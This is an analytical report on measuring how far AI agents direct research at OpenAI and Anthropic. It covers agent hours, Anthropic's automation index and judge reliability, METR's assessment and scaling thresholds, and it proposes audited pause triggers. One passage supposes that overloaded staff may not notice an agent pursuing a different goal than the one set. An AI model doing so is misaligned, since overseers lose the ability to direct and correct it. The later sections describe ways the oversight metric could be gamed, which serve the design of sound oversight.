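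OpenAI should be able to check its classifications more easily than companies that study the public, because it can ask its own researchers. Each month it could pick 200 sessions at random and ask the researchers who ran them whether the agent succeeded, who chose the experiment and what they had to correct. A sample of that size would estimate a rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points. Researchers might play down the agent's part in their own ideas, but their answers would at least cover decisions missing from the logs.

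OpenAI's 18 November follow-up uses a simpler measure, the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI changed its method for these figures, so they don't continue the September series. It also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

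That caution is important because success varies so much by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running models and serving them to users. If a fifth of a team's tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would complete 36% of them alone. If monitoring grew to three fifths of the tasks, agents would complete 57% alone without improving at either kind of task. The token data suggest that monitoring did grow, although OpenAI has reported no shift nearly as large as the one in this example.

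### Agent hours at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most widely reported figure from September measured agents' running time. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours for each day a researcher worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a November figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

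Anthropic published a similar count for its own workforce in October. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March and were six times as high by August. Anthropic's figure covers the whole company while OpenAI's covers only research, and the companies may count running time differently, so the two ratios don't show that Anthropic is further ahead.

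It could matter a lot whether the six hours include time agents spent waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. At that rate, the agents worked for only 1.2 hours if the six include waiting, and their sessions lasted about 30 hours if the six exclude it.

Neither ratio shows who directs the research. A researcher who designs an experiment with nine training runs and has an agent watch each one overnight for ten hours uses 90 agent-hours, or more than 11 agent-workdays. Another researcher spends ten minutes each morning asking an agent what to do and follows its advice all day. Her ratio is 0.02 to one, although the agent chose the work. The time agents spend waiting for input is also an unclear sign of human direction, since the person may be weighing a difficult choice, approving a routine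 command, or busy with another agent.

The number of agent hours limits how closely people can supervise. With six agent hours for every employee hour, an employee who did nothing but review agents would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Anthropic found that the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%, and that its non-technical staff would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People who can't read the output can still set the goals, but they will find it harder to notice when an agent has pursued a different goal.

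Running time is also a poor measure of what the agents achieve. Kahn described OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays as "more than three days of research output", but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that output rises in proportion to running time.

In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier coding agents. By that estimate, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so each person's agents replace roughly two thirds of a colleague. Measured by running time, the same agents would count as 5.7 colleagues. The question was hypothetical, and a team's output may not be proportional to its size, but people who work with the agents every day seem to value an agent-hour at far less than a human hour.

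### What people still decide

According to OpenAI, its staff still choose the research priorities and pick out the ideas and results worth following up. They also decide when to expand, halt or release a system. It gives detailed figures on tokens and hours but no measurement for this claim.

The statement may well be accurate, but AI could still be directing much of the work. People can judge which ideas to pursue even when an agent wrote every idea on the list. Saying that people set priorities also doesn't establish who chooses the next experiment within a project, and the researcher in the arithmetic example did most of her directing through those choices. GovAI's proposed survey of high-stakes decisions would cover part of this.

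OpenAI's November interviews are more relevant to this classification than its token counts are. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing around the start of September. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

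Interviews are weak evidence of how much has changed, because people may misremember where an idea came from and OpenAI, which sells Codex, has reason to publish flattering examples. But these interviews suggest that agents began to contribute ideas between one model and the next. This change would barely show in a token count, because an important insight may fit in a paragraph. The Rundown AI contrasts OpenAI's success rates with an estimate from Anthropic that more directly addresses who leads. Anthropic put Claude's share of its AI research and development at 26% in August.

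## Anthropic's index of how much AI research Claude leads

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from its R&D Automation Index, introduced on 17 September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public and governments to follow how far AI systems are building their own successors. Anthropic started from what its staff worked on, with or without Claude, and then judged how much of each kind of work Claude does. OpenAI's figures start from its agents' logs, so they leave out work that researchers do without an agent.

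### From a week's messages to a list of tasks

For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the departments that do AI research and development. A Claude research agent searched Slack messages and internal documents over many steps to reconstruct what each person did that week. This produced a list of about 15,000 tasks. Anthropic arranged the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, each representing a kind of work. The finest level has 378 nodes, with an average of about 40 tasks each.

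The researcher whose model became worse at arithmetic might have been in the sample. She might have asked on Slack whether anyone else had seen the drop, and put her plot in a shared document with a note that the learning rate was not the cause. From these records, the research agent could list "decide what to test next" as one of her tasks, even if she made that decision without AI. A log of her session with the coding agent would contain only the instructions that followed from that decision.

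Anthropic then froze the list so that it could rate the same tasks at different dates. A research agent gathers evidence on how staff do the work, and a separate Claude model, the judge, uses the evidence to assign an automation level from AL0 to AL5.

A one-month sample captures common work better than rare work. For example, a company may decide only once or twice a year whether to start a very large training run. The July basket of 15,000 tasks would include that decision at most once, even though it can determine what hundreds of people and agents do for months.

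The headline share also depends on how much each node counts. If all 378 of the finest nodes counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting nodes by their number of tasks could give a very different share. For example, a team's work might consist of 60 tasks writing experiment code, 30 monitoring runs, 20 analysing results, eight choosing the next experiment and two setting the team's priorities. If Claude leads the coding and the monitoring, it leads 40% of the work when the five nodes count equally and 75% when they are weighted by tasks. If it then takes over both kinds of decision, the equally weighted share doubles to 80%, while the task-weighted share rises only to 83%. Weighting by tasks would therefore make the index rise very little as AI took over the choice of what to study.

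### What "leads" leaves to the person

In August 2026, the judge rated 26% of the work AL4, meaning that Claude led it, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. The table applies the levels to a data pipeline (a chain of programs that collects and cleans training data) that has stopped working overnight.

| Level | How the pipeline gets repaired | Share of work, August 2026 |
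|---|---|---|
| AL2 or below | An engineer finds the fault, perhaps with Claude explaining an error message | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | She tells Claude which stage to examine, then chooses between the repairs it drafts | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | She asks Claude to get the pipeline working; it finds the cause, then writes and tests a repair, which she approves | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Claude detects the failure, repairs it and restarts the pipeline; she reads about it later | 0% |

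At AL4 the engineer still decides that the pipeline needs fixing now, and she can reject the repair. Somebody also decided what data the pipeline should collect, which is a different task with its own rating. The statement that Claude leads 26% of AI research means that Claude does most of the work, from a fairly general request, on kinds of task that make up 26% of the total, though it could be read as saying that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of the projects. All of those tasks could be repairs, scripts and monitoring, with people choosing every question. That would fit Anthropic's view in June that Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals.

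The levels can differ widely within a single research project. *When AI builds itself* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Designing experiments was therefore at or near AL5 in this project, while choosing the problem was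 at the bottom of the scale.

The index gives each node one level for everything in it, so it could correctly rate experiment design across the whole company at AL3 even if some of that work belonged at another level. This also weakens the finding that nothing has reached AL5. If Claude repairs 15 of 40 failed pipelines alone and engineers approve the other 25 repairs, AL4 is a sensible rating for the node, even though no human was involved in more than a third of its tasks. The basket may also be missing work that agents do by themselves, because Anthropic compiled it from what people did in a week. An agent following a standing instruction would appear only if somebody mentioned it.

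### Rating February with a list from July

A fixed basket avoids a problem with OpenAI's success rates, which can rise just because researchers delegate more of the easier work. But this basket reflects July's work, so Anthropic's comparison with February applies July's mix of work to an earlier time. People tend to do more of a task once AI makes it easier, so the July basket probably contains more of the work that Claude had taken over than a February basket would.

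The effect can be large. Suppose monitoring grew from 10% of the work in February to 30% in July, and in August Claude led all the monitoring and a tenth of everything else. Claude would then lead 37% of the work using the July basket, but 19% using the February one. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they track prices while shopping habits change, and one remedy is to calculate the index with both baskets. Anthropic could do that by reconstructing a sample of its staff's weeks from February, if it kept the messages.

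A retrospective rating also depends on what people wrote down at the time. An engineer who handed a job to Claude in February may not have recorded it, and a judge that finds little evidence of delegation will probably choose a low level. Other data from Anthropic give some reason to think that Claude led more of the work in February than the index's 1%. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate was therefore about 26% in November 2025 and presumably higher by February.

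The two figures can still both be right, because the index measures what people normally do, and people may keep directing a tool closely after it no longer needs close direction. Claude also judged whether those sessions succeeded, so the 76% is uncertain too. But if the judge rated February too low, the index overstates how fast Claude's role grew, while the August level is unaffected.

### How well the judge agrees with staff

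Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with ratings by its own staff. The two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members matched each other exactly less often, 35% of the time. These figures are less reassuring after accounting for how often raters would agree by chance.

Suppose that two raters each gave AL3 to 65% of tasks and AL4 to 26%, roughly the August distribution. By chance, they would both choose AL3 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the time and both choose AL4 0.26 × 0.26 = 7% of the time. The lower levels would add a little, bringing chance agreement to about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18 for the observed agreement of 59%. That is a poor score, similar to the classifier's worst result in the earlier study of collaborative and directive messages.

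If the remaining 9% of ratings were all AL2, the 97% would also be nearly worthless as evidence of agreement. Two raters could differ by more than one level only when one chose AL2 and the other AL4. That would happen by chance 2 × 0.09 × 0.26 = 4.7% of the time, so raters who paid no attention to the tasks would be within one level of each other about 95% of the time.

This is only an illustration, because staff almost certainly spread their ratings differently from the judge. If they had used the levels in the judge's proportions, they would have matched each other about half the time by chance, but they matched only 35% of the time. The judge's agreement with staff looks better if staff ratings were more spread out. If staff gave AL1 to 10% of tasks, AL2 to 25%, AL3 to 45% and AL4 to 20%, chance agreement between the judge and a staff member would be about 37%, and kappa would be about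 0.35. Chance would also put the two within one level only 83% of the time, so the observed 97% would be somewhat informative. Staff would barely agree with each other beyond chance, with a kappa of about 0.05. Anthropic would need to publish a full table of the judge's levels against the staff's levels to show which assumption is closer.

The judge's 59% agreement with staff is also hard to reconcile with the 35% agreement between staff members. If 44% of staff would rate a task AL3 and the rest would split evenly between AL2 and AL4, two staff members chosen at random would agree 35% of the time. A judge could then match at most 44% of staff, by answering AL3. If the other answers were spread evenly across the five remaining levels and staff still agreed 35% of the time, a judge could match at most about 56%. The 59% must therefore come from tasks or people that differ from those in the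 staff comparison, unless the samples were small enough for chance to explain the gap. For example, the people compared with the judge may have rated their own work, while the staff pairs may have included people from different teams who use Claude differently. Staff would also agree with the judge more often if they had seen its answer before giving their own.

Low agreement among staff makes it hard to say what a correct rating would be. If a panel of people who do the work rated each node separately and then discussed their differences, their ratings would be a better standard for the judge than any single colleague's.

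The evidence collection that precedes the judge's rating also needs checking. The research agent selects the messages and documents used as evidence, and if it tends to find threads in which people praise Claude's work, even an unbiased judge will rate too high. Staff who rated from the same evidence would be misled in the same direction, so their agreement with the judge wouldn't reveal the problem. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, says that outside verification would take a method common to all companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, though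 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Errors at the cutoff

The 59% and 97% figures together imply that 38% of the judge's ratings were exactly one level away from the staff member's. Such an error changes the headline share if it confuses AL3 with AL4, but not if it confuses AL2 with AL3.

Far more work was at AL3 than at AL4, so errors that are equally likely in both directions inflate the share of work that Claude is judged to lead. If Claude led 15% of the work, another 75% was at AL3, and the judge put one in five tasks from each level in the other, it would miss 3 percentage points of Claude-led work and wrongly add 15 points from AL3. The index would be 27%.

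The low February figure limits how often the judge can have wrongly raised AL3 work to AL4. If it had done so for a fifth of AL3 work in February, the measured share could have stayed below 1% only if less than 5% of the work was at AL3. A rise from under 5% at AL3 to over 90% at AL3 or above in six months is hard to believe. If 40% of the work was at AL3 in February, which seems more plausible, the judge can have wrongly raised at most 2.5% of it. The same rate would add less than 2 points in August, when roughly 70% of the work was at AL3, so nearly all of the 26% would be real.

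That argument assumes the judge makes the mistake equally often at both dates, but errors are more likely for work close to the boundary, and much more work was close to it in August. A simple model shows how much this could matter. In it, each piece of work has an exact position on the scale, such as 3.3, and the judge rounds it to the nearest level. If the positions follow a bell curve centred on 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.45, then 25% of the work is at AL4, 94% at AL3 or above and almost none at AL5, which is close to the August results. Moving the centre down to 2.4 puts 0.7% at AL4, which fits February.

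If the judge placed everything a tenth of a level higher, the February share would rise from 0.7% to 1.3%, which hardly anyone would notice, but the August share would rise from 25% to 33%. A low February figure therefore can't rule out a small upward bias in the judge that matters a great deal in August.

Under the same model, the share at AL4 grew more than 25-fold while the average level rose by only 0.8. If the average kept rising at that pace, Claude would lead half the work a little over two months after August. Growth in the share would then have to slow as it neared 100%, even if the average kept rising at the same pace. A government or company that set a limit at, say, 50% would get more warning from the average level than from the share itself.

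### Can Claude choose a better next step?

The index describes how Anthropic's staff work, which can differ from what Claude could do if they let it decide more. Anthropic tested the latter separately and published the results in June 2026. The test used real Claude Code sessions from January to March in which Anthropic's researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark.

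In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher pursued a direction that led away from the solution before the work got back on track, for a total of 129 moments. It then showed various Claude models only the part of the session before the detour and asked each one what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's actual choice. The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

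In the arithmetic investigation, the moment might come after accuracy has fallen at all three learning rates. If the researcher had spent a day trying a fourth rate before checking the data, Anthropic could cut the record off just before that day and see whether a model suggests checking the data right away. Choosing the next step in a study is part of what AI-directed research requires, so the test measures something that usage shares and token counts can't. But the researcher chose the problem, and the test doesn't measure whether a model would have picked a better one.

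Anthropic measured the 64% on moments it chose because the person's decision had room for improvement, so the figure doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic itself says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. Any sensible alternative will often beat a choice selected for having gone badly, and Opus 4.5 beat those choices only about half the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were like those in the first test and the rest like those in the second, a model that won 64% and 20% of the time would win about 31% overall. It would win more than half overall only if decisions like those in the first test made up more than two thirds of the total.

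Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge favours other Claude models, and the 20% is good evidence that it doesn't always do so. The result is weaker evidence against hindsight bias. In the first set, the record showed that the researcher's detour failed, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it stayed hidden. In the second set, the record showed the researcher's move working out, which probably made the judge more likely to favour the researcher. The gap between 64% and 20% may therefore be partly due to the judge having access to how the sessions ended.

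The judge is also given only the session, so it may miss the reason for an apparent detour. A researcher may take one because a colleague needs the answer, or because the more direct experiment would use computing power that the team doesn't have. Claude helped in these sessions, so it may have suggested some of the detours, and in those cases the test would compare a newer model with an older one.

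The rise over time is more informative than either percentage because every model was tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the 13-point rise would be barely larger than its own margin of about 12 points. Using the same moments for both models probably narrows that margin, by an amount that depends on how often the two models won on the same ones. Anthropic calls the result an early signal, which seems about right.

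A fairer version of the test would pick moments at random from all research sessions, however they ended, and carry out both suggestions from the same starting point. For the arithmetic problem, this would take a few extra training runs on a small model for each moment tested.

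## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic and the thresholds for automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined a point at which the automation of AI research calls for action, and neither definition depends on who directs the research. Anthropic's definition is in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that took effect in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

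The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it makes fully automated AI research possible, which OpenAI judges by either of two signs.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What it concerns | What a log-based share could show |
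|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's doubling | Progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Pace and its cause | Nothing about pace, something about the cause |
| OpenAI's High | AI helps each researcher as much as a good engineer would | What a model contributes | How much people use it, not what the use is worth |
| OpenAI's Critical, early sign | An agent better than human research scientists | What a model could do | Little, if people don't yet let it lead |
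| OpenAI's Critical, late sign | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Pace | Nothing |

A company could pass Anthropic's threshold while people chose every experiment, provided that agents ran the experiments fast enough. It could also let agents choose every experiment and stay below the threshold, if they chose no better than people and the computers were already busy. The share of AI-led work is most useful for judging the threshold's second condition, that AI caused the faster progress. If progress doubled while the logs showed agents doing very little, something else would have to be the cause.

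### What METR examined at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic and a review of what the company had written about this in its August risk report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

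METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

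That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

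METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible than a one-time jump. It placed them on the same timeline as public models by using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's staff. With public models alone, one could argue that a single model, Mythos, produced a one-time jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, goes further than METR and argues that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

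METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to write, and now try far more of them. In that account, people still come up with the ideas and AI carries out more of them.

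METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If both findings are right, progress can double well before AI directs the research.

Readers can check little of this assessment because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reasons for the 80% are also missing, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight METR gave to usage data. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seeing it would therefore not have settled the question for everyone.

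### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that less than doubled the pace of research. METR read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

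In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which appears to be the same factor of two. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concludes from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic has crossed it.

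Her reading is reasonable, and the wording "observe or expect" supports it, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling to happen. But METR's estimate uses a different baseline from the policy. The policy compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the best earlier rate was, say, 20% above that average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the best rate.

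The other gap concerns attribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Whether 1.7 is enough depends on how Anthropic applies its second condition. It is enough if total progress must double and AI must be a plausible main cause, but it falls just short if AI alone must double progress.

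### What staff estimates can show

Anthropic's evidence from earlier in the year was much weaker. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its best model automating research, and relied partly on an internal survey of 16 staff. In its May review, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

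One answer in 16 is 6% of the sample. Even if all 16 people had answered "no", up to about 17% of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed. METR accepted the conclusion about risk, but on other grounds, such as its own tests of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it, the situation METR described in November.

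Estimates of personal productivity have a different problem, because people may mean different things by the same number. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research describes one thing this could mean, which is that the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having staff who did everything, from meetings to thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought a gain of that kind very unlikely. By October the average answer in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

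Twelve times may be more plausible than it sounds, because Cotra reaches a similar figure by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods, and growth in the two adds up. If compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that increase, which Cotra puts at four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so she arrives at about ten times.

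The calculation depends on a simple model and an uncertain doubling, and its match with the polls could be a coincidence. But it explains how staff can report a gain of 12 while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

### Counting code

Companies publish figures on code more often than on any other sign of automation. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's mid-2026 account, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Infobae's October report on the securities filing, says the share has since passed 90%. Because the share is already close to 100%, it will hardly change if Claude also starts choosing the experiments.

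Output per engineer has no upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the level of earlier years, although Anthropic called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". By the third quarter it was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much eight times the code would speed up research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that their output is the geometric mean of the two. Eight times the code with no gain elsewhere would raise a researcher's output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI doesn't supply, so on one estimate of how much labour matters, overall progress would rise by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

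The answer barely changes if code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work. In that case researchers spend less time coding and more on other work, so to produce eight times the code they must be coding more than eight times as fast.

Kwa's bigger worry is that AI tends to write more lines for the same job, and that people now ask for scripts and charts they would never have written by hand. If half of the code were almost worthless and the rest were 1.5 times as wordy, eight times the lines would be 2.7 times the useful code, and a researcher's gain would be about 1.6. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion that the gain probably exceeds two, partly for this reason. Applying the same formula to 45 times the code, without that adjustment, gives a gain of 6.7 per researcher and 2.8 in overall progress. That is near the top of METR's range, which suggests that much of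 the new code is padding.

A July 2026 experiment assessed the quality of AI research, not just its quantity. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, and the original authors rejected both results. Logs of those projects would have correctly shown AI building and running everything, but not that the work had failed. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and models have improved since.

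| Indicator at Anthropic | Latest figure | What could change it while people keep directing the research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | A different grouping of tasks, or a more generous judge |
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 90%, September 2026 | Engineers stop typing but still specify each change |
| Code per engineer | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Longer code, or code of little use |
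| Staff estimates of their own speed | About 12 times, October 2026 | Enthusiasm, and who chooses to vote |
| Pace on capability benchmarks | About 1.9 times, October 2026 | Hiring, or a slow period used for comparison |

The share of work that Claude leads is the only measure meant to describe how people and AI divide the work. This is the argument for using it, or a similar measure, in a rule that would slow or pause research.

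### Log-based shares as a trigger for a pause

A law or an agreement between companies could require a pause once AI led more than a set share of a company's research, as measured from its logs and records. Such a rule would probably have to bind several companies at once, since Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same.

Anthropic published its August share on 17 September, and METR's assessment of the July models came out 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels and estimate that AI could replace all of a company's human researchers in late 2027. Their other methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. On any of these forecasts, a four-month reporting lag would use up much of the time left to react.

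Publication causes most of this delay, though, and measurement very little. A company stores sessions as they happen, and a classifier can label them the next day. A benchmark trend takes longer, because an analyst needs several new models to see a change in slope. A rule could therefore require companies to send weekly figures directly to an outside body, with the threshold set well below the level that would cause alarm. It could also use the word "expect," as Anthropic's policy does, so that a crossing the company foresees would count. But forecasts are a weak safeguard on their own. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive model forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance of the AI-driven speed-up they now infer at under 4%.

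A team could run agents through a tool that the classifier doesn't cover, without any intention to evade the rule. The best remedy is to compare the logs with the token counts from the servers that run the company's models. If the servers produced 100 billion tokens for internal research in a month and the labelled logs account for 85 billion, the company has to explain the other 15%. A rule could count unexplained work as AI-led, so that hiding work would move a company closer to the threshold. In this example, an AI-led share of 20% in the logs would become 0.85 × 20% + 15% = 32%.

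This would not catch agents rented from another company. An auditor would need purchase records to find those. It also requires access to computing data, which a company may refuse to give. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through METR's assessment. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

A company could lower AI's measured share of work by redrawing the task list. Suppose a list has ten equally weighted kinds of work and AI leads four of them, or 40%. If the company splits three of the other six into two kinds each, AI leads four of 13, or 31%. A fixed list prevents this but misses newer kinds of work, so an outside body could require a share for both the old list and the new one, and apply the rule if either share crosses the threshold. The outside body would also have to draw the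 sample for the new list, or the company could still decide which work got onto it.

The August risk report shows how a company's assessment of itself can mislead without anyone stating a falsehood. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with a private estimate just below two, but it gave readers a different impression. For the 26% figure, one Anthropic model gathered the evidence and another rated it.

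Embedded evaluators are the strongest answer, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best test of them so far. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and reported better access than it had expected. It could also disclose that redactions mattered, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and decide what the public would learn. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not have that worry. Mowshowitz proposes that the US Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and METR see the evidence.

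Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, since a rule meant to slow a race should not require publishing methods that speed it up. Log-based shares have an advantage over METR's redacted evidence because they reveal less to rivals. A rival learns little from the fact that Claude leads the monitoring of training runs, and Anthropic published its 26% figure while withholding its estimates of algorithmic progress. A trigger based on shares could be public, with the more sensitive evidence going to a regulator in confidence.

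Once a pause depends on a number, people will look for easy ways to lower it. A task drops from AL4 to AL3 when a person makes the choices, so a company could have its agents offer three options and recommend one, and let engineers click on the recommendation without reading the other two.

Auditors could look for approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the work, or for people who never refuse. They could also interview the researchers, who know whether they are making the choices themselves. If a company stays under the threshold by putting people back in charge of the choices, the rule has worked. But this is hard to distinguish from people approving work without reviewing it, and when billions of dollars depend on the answer, a company can afford to make those approvals look thoughtful.

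Securities law gives companies some reason to report accurately. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet its threshold less than three months after it had told the public that research was not yet going twice as fast. Progress in between may explain the change, but so may the penalties for misleading investors, which do not necessarily apply to a risk report that a company publishes voluntarily. Companies that sell AI agents also have a commercial reason to report high automation, which works against the pressure to report low automation.

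The pressure would be weaker if crossing the threshold first gave outside evaluators the right to enter the company, see the unredacted evidence and judge who is making the decisions, with a pause depending on what they found. A company would then have much less to gain from lowering its share by a few points, and an error as large as Anthropic's judge could plausibly make would lead to an inspection instead of months of lost research.
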